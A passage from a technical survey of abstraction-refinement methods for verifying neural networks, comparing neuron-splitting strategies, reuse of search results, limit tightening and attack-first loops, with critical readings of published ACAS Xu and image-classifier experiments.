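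With a limit of 5, x = 1 is a spurious counterexample. The neuron d₁ outputs 2 and its abstract neuron outputs 3, but d₁ scores 0 because its incoming weights match the abstract ones. Its weights from u₁ and u₂ are both −1, the same as the abstract weight, and its weight from r has not changed. The other neurons have the same values as their abstract neurons, so they also score 0. The algorithm starts with a best score of 0 and accepts only higher scores, so it ends without choosing a neuron. An implementation needs a fallback for this case, such as splitting any group that still has more than one member.

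The program can fix both faults by comparing the abstract weight with the sum of v's weights from all the neurons in u's group, instead of with w(u, v). For q, the sum is 3 + 3 = 6, which equals the abstract weight, so the score is 0. For d₁, the sum is −2 and the abstract weight is −1, so the score is 1·1 = 1. The program then splits d₁ from d₂ and recovers the exact output.

This correction always finds a neuron that can be split. Consider the first layer in which some neuron v has a different value from v̄ at the spurious input. All values in the preceding layer still match, so v and v̄ can differ only if one of the totals differs from its abstract weight. That gives v a positive score. A neuron alone in its group always has matching totals and scores 0, so the program cannot choose it. (A bias counts here as one more incoming weight.)

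The corrected score can still pick a neuron in the wrong layer, because the value difference includes errors from earlier layers. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are as before, and the second layer has a neuron d₁ with weight 10 from each of them and a neuron d₂ with weight 10.1 from each. The output is d₁ + d₂, which is 60.3 at x = 1. After full merging, the abstract source outputs 2, the second abstract neuron outputs 20.2·2 = 40.4, and the network outputs 80.8. Merging d₁ with d₂ adds little error, since their weights are almost equal. But d₁'s value has risen from 30 to 40.4, mostly because of the merged sources, so its score is 0.2·10.4 = 2.08, while s₁ scores 1. Splitting off d₁ lowers the output only to 80.4, while splitting s₁ from s₂ would lower it to 60.6.

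To separate the two kinds of error, a program can feed the original values of s₁ and s₂ into the merged neuron, which then outputs 10.1·1 + 10.1·2 = 30.3, only 0.3 above d₁.

### Undoing recorded merges

Liu and colleagues choose among recorded merges and freezes instead of individual neurons. A dependency graph shows which of these steps the program can undo. A merge depends on the merges that produced its two neurons and on earlier merges in the adjacent layers. In the proof's ordering, every step also depends on earlier freezes in later layers.

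Among the available steps, the program picks the one with the highest profit at the spurious input. For a frozen neuron, the profit is the difference between its true value and the constant that replaced it. For a merge that produced v̄, the printed formula is

|Σₖ vₖ(x) − v̄(x)|,

where the vₖ are the original neurons that v̄ represents. This contains no weights, so it avoids the comparison that causes trouble in deeper networks. A neuron that is alone in its group is not a candidate either, unless it is frozen.

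Taken literally, however, the formula subtracts the abstract value once from the sum of the members' values, which doesn't measure the error. Two identical neurons that both output 4 would have a profit of |8 − 4| = 4, although merging them loses nothing. In the fully merged running example at (1, 1), the three neurons output 0, 3 and 0 and the abstract neuron outputs 3, so the profit is 0, even though the abstract network outputs 36 and the original outputs 9. Since the algorithm requires a profit above 0, it would choose no step. The formula makes more sense if it subtracts the abstract value from each member's value separately. The profit is then 3 + 0 + 3 = 6 at (1, 1) and 0 for the two identical neurons.

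With only one group, the profit has little influence, because the order of the merges determines which one the program can undo. Liu and colleagues choose that order by estimating losses, using the midpoint of each neuron's range as its typical value. They select the neuron with the lowest midpoint and compare the estimated losses from freezing and merging it. The loss from freezing is the distance from the midpoint to the constant. The loss from merging is the sum, over the two neurons, of each neuron's midpoint multiplied by the relative change in its incoming weights.

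In the running example, the midpoints are 0.5 for v₁, 2 for v₂ and 1 for v₃, so v₁ comes first. The estimated losses are:

- Freezing v₁ at its upper bound of 1 costs |1 − 0.5| = 0.5.
- Merging v₁ with v₂ changes v₁'s weights by 4 in total, relative to a total size of 3, and leaves v₂'s unchanged. The loss is (4/3)·0.5 ≈ 0.67.
- Merging v₁ with v₃ changes the weights of each by 1 in total, relative to sizes of 3 and 5. The loss is (1/3)·0.5 + (1/5)·1 ≈ 0.37.

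The program therefore merges v₁ with v₃. If it again uses the midpoint of the range for the new neuron, merging that neuron with v₂ has a score of 0.75, lower than the score of 1 for freezing it, so v₂ joins the group last. With (1, 0) as a sample input and a limit of 31, merging stops there, at an output of 48. After the first spurious counterexample, the program can undo only the last merge. Undoing it splits off v₂, gives an output of 30 and proves the property.

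Undoing merges can also divide a group into two large parts. In the example with fifty neurons of weight 1 and two of weight 10, a program that merges the closest neurons first would combine the fifty into one group and the two into another before joining the groups. Undoing the last merge gives the exact output of 70 in one step. Splitting off single neurons would take at least two steps, and the first wouldn't lower the output.

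With dependency graphs, the program may have to undo many harmless merges before it can undo a harmful one. *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* criticises the graphs for limiting refinement in this way. Its tool, ARVerifier, ranks the merged neurons by their values at the spurious input, their weights and their depth in the network, and restores the one with the highest priority. For merges, such limits are unnecessary if the weights between groups are calculated as sums of maxima.

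Before each new query, Liu and colleagues keep refining until the spurious input is gone. This saves verifier time but doesn't correct a poor choice of neuron. In the example with fifty-one neurons, one split per round could require fifty-one queries. If the verifier returns x = 1, repeated splits would take only two queries, but the second would still check the full network.

### Difference, gradient and look-ahead

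Chau and colleagues compare three culprit strategies using their own kind of abstraction, which replaces each removed neuron with a weighted sum of basis neurons. They call an input a counterexample if the abstract network labels it differently from the original network, whether or not it violates a property. When they find one, they restore removed neurons.

The difference-guided rule restores the neuron whose true value differs most from its replacement. Suppose the basis in the running example contains only v₂. Orthogonal projection on the three sample inputs (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) replaces v₁ with 0.16·v₂ and v₃ with 0.32·v₂. The abstract network is then 5.08·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), which outputs 20.32 at (1, 0) instead of 25. At that input, v₁ is replaced by 0.64 instead of 1, a difference of 0.36, and v₃ by 1.28 instead of 2, a difference of 0.72. The rule therefore restores v₃, which raises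 the output to 23.2, whereas restoring v₁ would raise it to 22.12.

In this kind of abstraction, a neuron with a score of zero is not a better choice to restore. The basis neurons keep their own incoming weights, so restoring v₃ has no effect on the replacement for v₁. In a single layer, the size of the correction is therefore the difference multiplied by the neuron's outgoing weight, and the rule ignores only the outgoing weight. If v₁'s outgoing weight were more than twice v₃'s, restoring v₁ would change the output more.

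In a network with several layers, a restored neuron's old incoming weights may refer to neurons no longer in the preceding layer. Chau and colleagues therefore record the weight that each replacement has moved to the basis neurons, and add that weight to the restored neuron's incoming weights. The neuron still does not immediately return to its original value, because it inherits the preceding layer's errors until the program restores neurons there as well.

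The gradient-guided rule is also meant to account for the effect on the output. It measures the error between the two networks' outputs with a loss function, such as the squared difference, and simulates one step of gradient descent on the basis neurons' incoming weights. The step changes the basis neurons' values and therefore the replacements. If z is a neuron's true value, r is its replacement before the step and r′ is its replacement after the step, the rule restores the neuron with the largest product (r′ − z)·(r − z).

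For a small step, r′ is close to r, so the product is close to (r − z)² and gives nearly the same ranking as the difference. In the example, a step of size 0.01 with squared error raises v₂'s value at (1, 0) from 4 to about 4.48. The products are about 0.10 for v₁ and 0.41 for v₃, compared with squared differences of 0.13 and 0.52. The gradient can even change the product in the wrong direction. If the step moves a replacement towards the neuron's true value, the product becomes smaller, although restoring that neuron would also improve the output. This may limit how much the rule gains from the gradient, at least in the form Chau and colleagues print.

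The look-ahead rule tries restoring each removed neuron in turn, then restores the one that brings the output closest to the original's. If it were applied to splits in the fully merged running example, it would compare the outputs 33, 30 and 40 and choose v₂. It doesn't need to treat outgoing weights, inherited errors or neurons that set a group's weights separately, because they all affect the output it measures.

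Chau and colleagues removed half of the neurons from several networks that recognise handwritten digits, then repaired 1,000 wrongly labelled inputs for each network. Look-ahead restored the fewest neurons, with a median of one or two per input. The gradient-guided rule needed noticeably more, and the difference-guided rule needed the most on every network. The median repair times in seconds run in the opposite order:

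| Hidden layers (100 neurons each) | Difference-guided | Gradient-guided | Look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.94 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 2.37 |

The paper's summary gives average times of less than 1 second, 1 second and 4 seconds, but a few extreme runs distort these averages. One run took more than two hours, which Chau and colleagues attribute to a probable fault in the machine. Based on median times, look-ahead takes about 55 to 80 times as long as the difference-guided rule.

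Even a two-second delay would often matter little in verification, because a single query can take minutes or hours. A prepared ACAS Xu network has at most 1,100 hidden neurons and about 181,000 weights leading into them. Trying every possible split of a single neuron would take at most 1,100 passes of about 181,000 multiplications each, or 2 × 10⁸ in total, plus the work of adjusting the weights. An ordinary processor can do this in about a second. Look-ahead will usually save time overall if it avoids even one query in a long run.

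A second experiment favours the difference-guided rule, however. Chau and colleagues removed a share of the neurons from a network with five hidden layers, then used refinement to restore 10% of the neurons, for example going from 90% removed to 80%. They compared the refined network's accuracy on new images with that of a network from which they had removed 80% directly. The difference-guided rule gave higher accuracy than direct removal, the gradient-guided rule and the look-ahead rule.

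This may be because look-ahead fits each repair closely to a single input. It also restored most of its neurons in the first hidden layer and few or none in later layers, while the other rules spread them more evenly. In a verifier, similarly, removing the current counterexample with as few splits as possible keeps the network small, but a different split might also prevent later false alarms. Evaluating each split at all the spurious inputs found so far would reduce this risk and require only more passes through the network.

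These results don't show which rule is best for CEGAR with merged neurons, because the experiments used abstract networks that aren't over-approximations and measured labels and accuracy instead of proofs. Merging also hides v₂ from the difference-based rules, an effect the experiments could not reveal. This should make look-ahead more useful for merged neurons than it was in these experiments.

The rules compare as follows:

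| Rule | Work for each candidate | Amount restored before the next query | Is the spurious input excluded by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of weight and value differences (Elboher and colleagues) | Compare its incoming weights and one value | One neuron | Not always |
| Profit of a recorded step (Liu and colleagues) | Compare values already calculated | As many steps as necessary | Yes |
| Difference-guided (Chau and colleagues) | Compare one value with its replacement | Most neurons per repaired input | Yes, if repeated as in the repair experiment |
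| Gradient-guided (Chau and colleagues) | Compare values after a shared gradient step | Fewer neurons | Yes, if repeated |
| Look-ahead (Chau and colleagues) | Run the changed network once | One or two neurons in the median | Yes, if repeated |

With any of these rules, the program can guarantee that it excludes the spurious input if it keeps restoring neurons until the network's output at that input is within the limit, and only then calls the verifier. In the worst case it restores the whole network, which meets the limit at that input by the definition of "spurious". The rules differ in how large the network is when the input is first excluded.

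### Refining without a culprit

A program can also refine the network without identifying a culprit neuron. *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, from 2025, does this by changing a single merging rate for the whole network. The rate determines how much to merge, and the program chooses which neurons to merge by comparing them in its usual way.

In the running example, a program would merge only the closest pair, v₁ and v₃, if the rate allowed two hidden neurons instead of one. The output at (1, 0) would then be 30, the same as after splitting off v₂. The program also builds each network from scratch, so it doesn't have to keep a bad split from an earlier round.

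A single rate adds neurons throughout the network, including in layers that did not contribute to the false alarm, and it doesn't guarantee that the new network excludes the spurious input. It uses the counterexample mainly as a signal to refine, much like the approach of Pulina and Tacchella, who tightened every neuron's approximation by the same factor. It makes most sense when refinement takes little compute and the closeness measure is good, or when the errors are spread so evenly that no neuron contributes much more than the others.

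### Searching all the abstractions at once

In *Learning DNN Abstractions using Gradient Descent*, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues make the more general objection that existing loops choose each refinement from local information about one spurious counterexample, and a series of poor choices can confine the search to poor abstractions. The example with fifty-one neurons is an extreme case. Once the loop has split off the first few neurons of weight 1, it never merges them again, so the network keeps growing even if each later split is the best available, and the loop cannot reach the two-neuron network that would have been enough.

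With gradient descent, the search can change all the parameters of the abstraction together and reverse an earlier change if it turns out badly.

The rescaling from the previous section shows how this can help, although scale factors are only one possible choice of parameters. With factors k₁, k₂ and k₃ for the incoming weights of v₁, v₂ and v₃, the fully merged network's output at (1, 0) becomes

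(5/k₁ + 3/k₂ + 4/k₃) · max(k₁, 4k₂, 2k₃).

With all three factors equal to 1, this is 12·4 = 48. The slopes are −20 for k₁, 36 for k₂ and −16 for k₃, so gradient descent raises k₁ and k₃ and lowers k₂. A step of size 0.01 changes the factors to 1.2, 0.64 and 1.16, which lowers the output to about 31.5. A second step of size 0.002 lowers it to about 29.8. The abstract network still reaches its maximum at (1, 0), so this proves the limit of 31 with a single hidden neuron and no splits. None of the culprit strategies can prove it this way, because they can only add neurons.

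In this example, a second step of the same size, 0.01, raises the output to about 39.7, because k₂ falls so far that v₃ now determines the maximum. The slope changes abruptly at such points, so a step that follows the old slope can overshoot. In deeper networks, gradient descent may also stop at settings that no small change improves, even if better ones exist. It takes more into account than a rule based on one split at a time, but it does not guarantee the best abstraction.

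The search also needs a quantity to minimise. Here it was the output at (1, 0), where both networks happen to reach their maximum. In general, the program can only evaluate the abstract network at selected inputs or use a bound on its output, so the verifier still has to check all the other inputs. Every setting of the parameters must also give an over-approximation. Scale factors meet this condition if the inputs are non-negative, but arbitrary changes to the weights would not.

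### When the activation function is the abstraction

Many verifiers keep every neuron and approximate the ReLU instead. Suppose a neuron's sum s lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The verifier allows the neuron's output to be any value that is at least 0, at least s and at most

u·(s − l)/(u − l).

These three lines form a triangle around the ReLU's graph. Replacing the ReLU with the triangle makes the problem linear but allows outputs that the real neuron cannot produce. These outputs can lead to a spurious counterexample, and the program must then choose which neuron to treat more precisely.

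For example, let n₁ = ReLU(x) and n₂ = ReLU(2x), with x between −1 and 1, and let y = 2n₁ − n₂. The true output is always 0. At x = 0, the triangle allows n₁ to be as high as 0.5 and n₂ to be 0, which gives y = 1. If the limit on y is 0.5, this is a false alarm. The relaxation error, the gap between the value the verifier used and the true value, is 0.5 for n₁ and 0 for n₂. Treating n₁ exactly lowers the highest possible output to 0, while treating only n₂ exactly leaves it at 1.

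The neuron with no error is the wrong choice here because each neuron has its own triangle, so n₂ does not determine the approximation of n₁ the way v₂ determined the weights of its group. The choice must still consider both a neuron's error and the effect of that error on the output, since a large gap in a neuron with a tiny outgoing weight has little effect.

In 2022, Demarchi and Guidotti tried a counterexample-guided loop for abstractions of activation functions. They ranked neurons by relevance and by relaxation error, but reported no gain. A plausible ranking may therefore not save time, even when the error can be assigned to individual neurons.

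DRG-BaB (2026) uses the spurious input to choose branches. In branch and bound (BaB), a verifier splits neurons into active and inactive cases and bounds the output in each. In the example, branching on n₁ gives y = 2x − n₂ with n₂ ≥ 2x in the active case, and y = −n₂ with n₂ ≥ 0 in the inactive case. The output is at most 0 in both cases, so this one split proves the property.

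## Making repeated queries cheaper

Each refinement splits one group and leaves most of the network unchanged, but in the basic loop the verifier starts the next query from scratch and repeats much of its earlier work. If the program undoes its merges in reverse order, the refined network's output never exceeds the previous network's. Any input that violates the property in the refined network therefore also violated it in the previous one, so the verifier can skip regions where it has already ruled out violations.

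### Carrying closed branches to the refined network

A branch of the verifier's search tree closes when the phases (active or inactive) fixed along it lead to a contradiction. Residual reasoning, which Elboher and colleagues proposed in 2022, stores the closed branches and uses them in the next query. Reusing them is difficult because a branch is a list of neurons and their phases, and a split replaces one of those neurons with two.

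A small network shows what carries over. It has one input x between 0 and 10 and four pos-inc neurons, all with outgoing weight 1:

| Neuron | Weighted sum | Merged into | Sum after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | x − 8 | t | x − 6 |
| v₂ | x − 6 | t | x − 6 |
| w₁ | 6 − 3x | s | 6 − x |
| w₂ | 2 − x | s | 6 − x |

Suppose the output must not exceed 10. The original network's output is at most 8, but the abstract network computes 2·ReLU(x − 6) + 2·ReLU(6 − x), which reaches 12 at x = 0. With t active, x is at least 6 and the abstract network's output is at most 8, so the verifier closes that branch. With t inactive, the verifier finds the counterexample x = 0, which is spurious.

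The program now splits t into v₁ and v₂. The merging rule gave t the larger weight and the larger bias, so its weighted sum is at least as high as either of theirs, and t is active whenever v₁ or v₂ is. A violation with v₁ or v₂ active would have been a violation in the previous network with t active, which the verifier has ruled out. The verifier can therefore set both neurons to inactive without branching on them.

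Elboher and colleagues state a weaker rule, that v₁ and v₂ cannot both be active. They rely on their result that a negative abstract sum implies a negative sum for at least one of the two neurons, but it implies a negative sum for both. Their rule leaves three of the four phase combinations open, whereas the stronger rule leaves only the one in which both neurons are inactive. For dec neurons the phases swap, so if the inactive branch of the abstract neuron closes, both restored neurons must be active.

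When the inactive branch of an inc neuron closes, the result can't be reused. As merging v₁ and v₃ in the running example showed, both neurons can be inactive at an input where the abstract neuron is active, and the verifier hasn't ruled out violations there. This restricts the method considerably, because higher values of inc neurons raise the output, so violations tend to lie where those neurons are active. In the fully merged running example with a limit of 31, only the inactive branch closes, so there is nothing to reuse.

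A closed branch usually fixes several neurons, and the inference then depends on all of them. Elboher and colleagues require three things before the verifier may skip a branch:

- Neurons in earlier layers, and the other neurons in the same layer, have the same phases in both searches. The split doesn't affect their values.
- The phases of the restored neurons match that of the abstract neuron.
- In later layers, every inc neuron is fixed as active and every dec neuron as inactive.

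The last condition reflects the fact that a split can only lower the values of later inc neurons and raise those of later dec neurons. An inc neuron that is active in the refined network was therefore also active before the split, but an inactive one may have been active before it. The condition is stricter than necessary, since a later neuron matters only if the closed branch fixed its phase. Requiring all later neurons to be fixed prevents the verifier from using the rule near the top of the tree, where it would save the most work. Like merging, the comparison of sums also assumes non-negative incoming values. If some are negative, the verifier could skip a branch that contains a genuine violation.

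Reusing closed branches means the verifier is no longer interchangeable, because Elboher and colleagues had to modify Marabou to record its branchings, store the closed branches, translate them after each split and test the conditions. Their program also undoes merges strictly in reverse order, rather than picking the neuron responsible for the spurious counterexample. It can reuse only the branches that the verifier closed before finding that counterexample, and there may be few of these if the counterexample came early.

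Residual reasoning improved modestly on the basic loop in a comparison on 1,080 ACAS Xu queries, 900 about robustness and 180 about safety, with a limit of two hours each. Timeouts fell from 125 to 102. Residual reasoning solved 28 queries that the basic loop did not, but failed on 5 that the basic loop solved. It was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119, and on more than 600 the two finished within five seconds of each other. The average number of search states fell by 21.5%, from 7.2 to 5.6, and search trees this small leave little to prune. The added code took 82 of the average 885 seconds.

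### Learned conflicts on a fixed network

In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) also reuse closed branches, but between queries about the same network. They call an infeasible combination of phases a conflict. By their definition, a later query refines an earlier one if both concern the same network and the later query's permitted inputs and violating outputs are subsets of the earlier one's. A split changes the network, so the definition doesn't cover the step from an abstract network to its refinement.

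When the network stays fixed, soundness follows almost immediately because each neuron's phase means the same thing in both queries. If an input satisfied the narrower query with the phases in a conflict, it would also satisfy the wider query with those phases, which the verifier has already ruled out. No conditions on layers or categories are necessary.

Their version of Marabou passes the conflicts to a SAT solver, a program for formulas built from true/false variables. At each point in the search, the solver checks the phases fixed so far. If they include a whole conflict, the verifier drops the branch. If they include all but one of a conflict's phases, the remaining neuron must take the opposite phase.

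Elsaleh and colleagues tested three tasks:

- **Robustness radius.** For 1,000 images of handwritten digits, the program searched for the largest safe perturbation by trying different radii. A query inherits conflicts only from queries with larger radii. Average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a factor of 1.35, and the number of images finished rose from 160 to 185.
- **Input splitting.** When a query times out, the program halves the input region and tries each half. On 491 queries from a spacecraft docking problem, average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a factor of 1.92.
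- **Explanations.** The program looked for a small set of pixels that by itself fixes the network's answer on a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts it could reuse, and on those the average set shrank from 849 to 844 pixels.

In the docking task, inherited conflicts pruned a branch or fixed a phase only 1.7 times per query on average. One such event can remove a large subtree, but part of the saving may come from the modified Marabou's ability to add and remove constraints without reloading the network, if the baseline lacks that feature.

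CEGAR could still use the technique within a single round. If an abstract query is too hard, the program can divide its input region, and the resulting subqueries can share conflicts because they concern the same abstract network. After refinement splits an abstract neuron, the program would need rules like those of residual reasoning to keep any of those conflicts.

### Tightening the limit

Cohen and colleagues leave the search alone and change the question. If merging raises the output by at least d at every permitted input, an abstract output only slightly above the limit c cannot indicate a real violation. Their tool, CEGARETTE, therefore asks whether the abstract network can exceed c + d. It obtains d from a lower bound l on the abstract network's output and an upper bound u on the original's:

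d = max(0, l − u).

This is sound because, at any input, the abstract output is never lower than the original output and differs from it by at least l − u. If the abstract output is at most c + d, the original output is at most c.

In their example, the inputs range from 20 to 21 and the limit is 800. The original network's output is at most 714, and the merged network's lies between 1,400 and 1,470. So d = 1,400 − 714 = 686, and the new limit is 800 + 686 = 1,486. This excludes every spurious counterexample whose abstract output is above 800 but no higher than 1,486. Here that covers all of them, because the merged network's output never exceeds 1,470, so one query on a network with one hidden neuron proves the property.

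That query was unnecessary, however, because the upper bound u is 714, which is below 800, so calculating it had already proved the property. A tightened query is unnecessary whenever it succeeds. Suppose d is positive and the verifier returns UNSAT. The abstract output is at least l and at most c + l − u, so l ≤ c + l − u, which gives u ≤ c. If u is above c, the abstract output exceeds both the old and new limits for every permitted input, so the tightening excludes nothing. If l is no higher than u, the limit doesn't change. In the running example, both networks output 0 at (0, 1), so d is 0.

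As printed, the method proves only what comparing u with c would also prove. A more useful d would compare the networks at the same input. With inputs from 1 to 21, the output ranges in the example overlap, so the formula gives 0. But the merged network computes 70x and the original computes 34x, so the gap at each input is 36x, which is at least 36. A program would have to bound the difference between the two networks directly to find such gaps.

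The measured gains are nonetheless large. Cohen and colleagues ran robustness queries on ACAS Xu, with a limit of two hours, and on three networks for handwritten digits, with a limit of three days:

| Networks | Finished, basic loop | Finished, CEGARETTE | Fewer refinement steps, basic loop | Fewer refinement steps, CEGARETTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 397 | 851 | 73 | 2 |
| Digits 1 | 396 | 576 | 1 | 283 |
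| Digits 2 | 230 | 718 | 0 | 133 |
| Digits 3 | 595 | 529 | 6 | 51 |

The last two columns count queries that both tools finished. Cohen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the tightened property and its effect on spurious counterexamples. The results on the first two digit networks fit that explanation, but those on ACAS Xu do not, because CEGARETTE rarely needed fewer steps there and, on the queries that both tools finished, was slower on 272 and faster on 115.

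CEGARETTE finished 397 ACAS Xu queries with simple interval bounds, the same number as the basic loop. It finished 833 with DeepPoly's bounds and 851 with symbolic bound tightening, which tracks each neuron's range as a formula in the inputs. Better bounds can prove more properties outright, as shown above. Marabou may also have used them in its own search, which would speed up queries whatever the limit.

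The baseline is another reason for caution. The basic loop timed out on 501 of 900 robustness queries here, compared with 116 of 900 in the residual reasoning experiments, which used the same time limit and processor model. If the queries are the same, as the descriptions suggest, more than half of the improvement on ACAS Xu could disappear against the stronger baseline.

### Attacking before verifying

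Early abstract networks exaggerate so much that their counterexamples are easy to find, and an exact verifier is an expensive way to find them. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CLEVEREST*, run an adversarial attack first. Like ARVerifier, they use projected gradient descent, with ten starts of ten steps each. The attack runs on the abstract network, and there are three possible outcomes:

1. It finds a violating input that also violates the property in the original network. The loop stops with SAT.
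2. It finds a spurious counterexample. The program refines the network and attacks again, without calling the verifier.
3. It finds nothing. The program then calls the verifier.

The attack doesn't affect soundness, because only the verifier can answer UNSAT and the program still tests every counterexample on the original network.

CLEVEREST also uses the attack to decide when to stop merging. After each merge, it attacks the new network and, if it finds a violation, stops and keeps the network from before that merge. This avoids the fault in the printed indicator-guided algorithm.

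The attack step helps most when the property is actually violated. Zhao and colleagues tested 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries, nearly all of them false, with a limit of three hours. CLEVEREST solved 877, most without calling the verifier, while the same loop without the attack step solved 860. On the queries that both solved, CLEVEREST was 29.5 times as fast on average.

Little of that speed-up is due to abstraction. The merging procedure first attacks the original network and, if it finds a violation, returns that network unmerged. CLEVEREST then attacks the same network again and will usually find a violation. The baseline uses the same merging procedure, so it has already found a genuine counterexample too, but the algorithm as printed discards the counterexample and runs the exact verifier on the full network. Attacking the original network before any verification would probably have been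 about as fast as CLEVEREST on these queries.

If Cohen and colleagues used the same 900 queries, a high share of the properties they tested CEGARETTE on were false. For a false property, u is above c, so the tightened limit excludes nothing. CEGARETTE's gain on ACAS Xu would then need another explanation, such as Marabou's use of better bounds.

True properties can gain as well, because each spurious counterexample from the attack replaces an exact query. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 90 queries, all true, that the "clear of conflict" score stays below another score when the other aircraft is distant:

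| First abstract network | Solved without attack step | Solved with attack step | Exact queries per property, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full merging | 41 | 61 | 2.24 → 1.09 |
| Merging stopped by the attack | 55 | 62 | 2.49 → 1.00 |

An attack took 0.26 seconds on average and an exact query about 1,007 seconds. The attack cannot replace the final query, because failing to find a violation doesn't prove that none exists. It therefore saves no time on a true property that the first abstract network already proves, and little on one whose final query takes most of the time. With full merging, CLEVEREST was only 1.09 times as fast on the queries that both versions solved. When the attack also decided where merging stopped, it was 1.64 times as fast.

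The rise from 41 to 61 solved queries mostly reflects wrong answers from the verifier in the basic loop. On 28 of the 90 queries, Marabou returned UNSAT for an abstract network that violated the limit. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this with a second verifier and counted these queries as unsolved. The basic loop failed to solve another 21 for other reasons, fewer than the 29 that CLEVEREST left unsolved. Some of the developers of Marabou and the original CEGAR tool confirmed the fault, which occurs in networks with both very small and very large weights. Merging can produce such networks because it adds up the outgoing weights of groups of neurons. CLEVEREST avoided the errors because its attack found counterexamples in those networks first, but it still relies on the same verifier for the final UNSAT.

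Combining CLEVEREST with residual reasoning would probably achieve less than their separate results suggest. Residual reasoning learns from exact queries on early abstract networks, but the attack removes those queries. With only one exact query per property, there is no earlier search tree to reuse. Learned conflicts could still help with that query if the program has to divide its input region.

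## What the experiments show

Elboher and colleagues ran the first experiments with the merging loop in 2020, on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Their program built and refined the abstract networks and sent every query to Marabou, with a limit of 20 hours per run. Verifiers have become much faster since, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

### The 2020 experiments on ACAS Xu

In the first experiment, Elboher and colleagues ran the loop twice on each query, once from the fully merged network and once from the larger network that indicator-guided merging produces. They expected starting from the larger network to be faster because it should need fewer refinements, but full merging was faster almost every time. They tentatively suggest that full merging leads to more rounds, but the early queries are so coarse that Marabou answers them easily. Indicator-guided merging can also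 produce poor groups, which the loop can split but not rearrange.

The other two experiments compared the loop, starting from full merging, with Marabou on its own. One checked two properties specific to collision avoidance on all 45 networks. The other used 900 robustness queries, 20 for each network. For the robustness queries, Elboher and colleagues picked inputs at which the best advice scored much lower than the second-best, and tested whether changing each input by at most 0.1 could make the second-best score as low as the best.

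| | Collision-avoidance properties | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 90 | 900 |
| Solved by the loop | 58 | 805 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Median time of the loop, queries both solved | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Median time of Marabou alone, queries both solved | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Average size of the loop's final network | 385 nodes | 104.4 nodes |

The original networks had 310 nodes, including inputs and outputs. In the first experiment, the final networks after full merging averaged 268.8 nodes.

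### What the medians leave out

A median over the queries that both tools solved leaves out those that only one solved. For the collision-avoidance properties, this hides part of the loop's advantage, because Marabou failed to solve at least 23 of the 58 queries that the loop solved. The median also covers only 35 queries at most. Marabou's median was 63,671 seconds (17.7 hours), so half of the shared queries took it at least that long, and a time limit slightly shorter than 20 hours would have removed many of them from the comparison.

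On the robustness queries, the loop performed worse than its median time suggests. Marabou alone solved all 805 queries that the loop solved, plus another 88, and neither tool solved the remaining 7. The loop spent 1,760 hours on those 88 queries without an answer, while a saving of 15 seconds on each of the other 805 would total less than three and a half hours. The real saving may be larger, since the median doesn't show how long the slowest queries took, but the loop's total time could easily have been longer than Marabou's even though its median was almost 600 times lower.

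A user could keep most of the benefit by running the loop for one minute and then switching to Marabou. This would add at most 15 hours over all 900 queries.

The times also cover only Marabou's queries. Preparing a 1,200-neuron network and merging its neurons in Python probably takes longer than 0.026 seconds, so the advantage on the easiest queries is smaller than it looks.

Elboher and colleagues do not report whether the two tools gave the same answers on the queries both solved. That check would have been useful because Marabou gave wrong UNSAT answers on merged networks in the CLEVEREST experiments described earlier. If the 2020 version had the same fault, some of the loop's answers to its 58 solved queries may be wrong.

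### What the final sizes mean

The robustness average of 104.4 nodes probably combines two very different groups of queries. A fully merged ACAS Xu network has about 30 nodes (24 hidden neurons, five inputs and one output). If 87% of the queries ended at 30 nodes and 13% at 600, the average would be 104. The median time of 0.026 seconds fits this pattern, since Marabou could hardly answer dozens of queries that quickly.

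Many of these queries may have ended with SAT, since nearly all the properties were false in the similar set that Zhao and colleagues used. When violating inputs are common, the first one the verifier finds in a coarse network is often genuine, and the loop stops at once. Small final networks would then be evidence that counterexamples were easy to find, not that small networks can prove robustness.

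The average of 385 nodes for the collision-avoidance properties is harder to explain. It is 24% above the original network's 310, yet the loop was still about 60 times as fast by the median. Elboher and colleagues suggest that many of the original neurons remained merged. The prepared network has 1,200 hidden neurons, so a network of 385 nodes still represents most of them in groups. But that alone does not explain why it should be easier to verify than the original, which has only 300 hidden neurons.

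One possible reason is that the number of neurons is a poor measure of difficulty. A verifier only has to split a neuron into cases if some permitted inputs make it active and others make it inactive. Merging can remove the need for a split. For example, the pos-inc neurons ReLU(x − 0.5) and ReLU(0.2 − x), with x between 0 and 1, can each be active or inactive. Their merged neuron has weight max(1, −1) = 1 and bias max(−0.5, 0.2) = 0.2, so it computes ReLU(x + 0.2), which is always active. In general, merging raises the sums of inc neurons, which pushes them towards always being active, and lowers the sums of dec neurons, which pushes them towards always being inactive.

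Copies of the same neuron also inflate the count. If neither the pos-inc nor the neg-inc copy of a neuron has been merged with other neurons, the two copies have identical incoming weights and are active on the same inputs. They count as two neurons, but the verifier only has to decide once whether both are active. Elboher and colleagues report the number of nodes but not how many neurons can switch between active and inactive, so their data cannot confirm either explanation.

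Going from about 30 nodes to 385 takes about 355 splits. With one split per round, as in the printed algorithm, the average solved query would have needed more than 350 calls to Marabou. A better culprit strategy could therefore plausibly save a lot of time.

### Larger networks and a second verifier

Liu and colleagues tested their tool, NARv, with two exact verifiers, Marabou and Planet. They used two networks. One recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The other classifies small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and has six hidden layers of 100 neurons. For each query, the verifier had to determine whether changing each pixel by at most δ could change the label. Liu and colleagues chose values of δ below but fairly close to the point where each network stops being robust, to make the queries hard. They allowed ten hours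 per query.

The table gives the number of solved queries, followed by the average time in seconds. There were 25 queries for each δ on the digit network and 12 on the photograph network.

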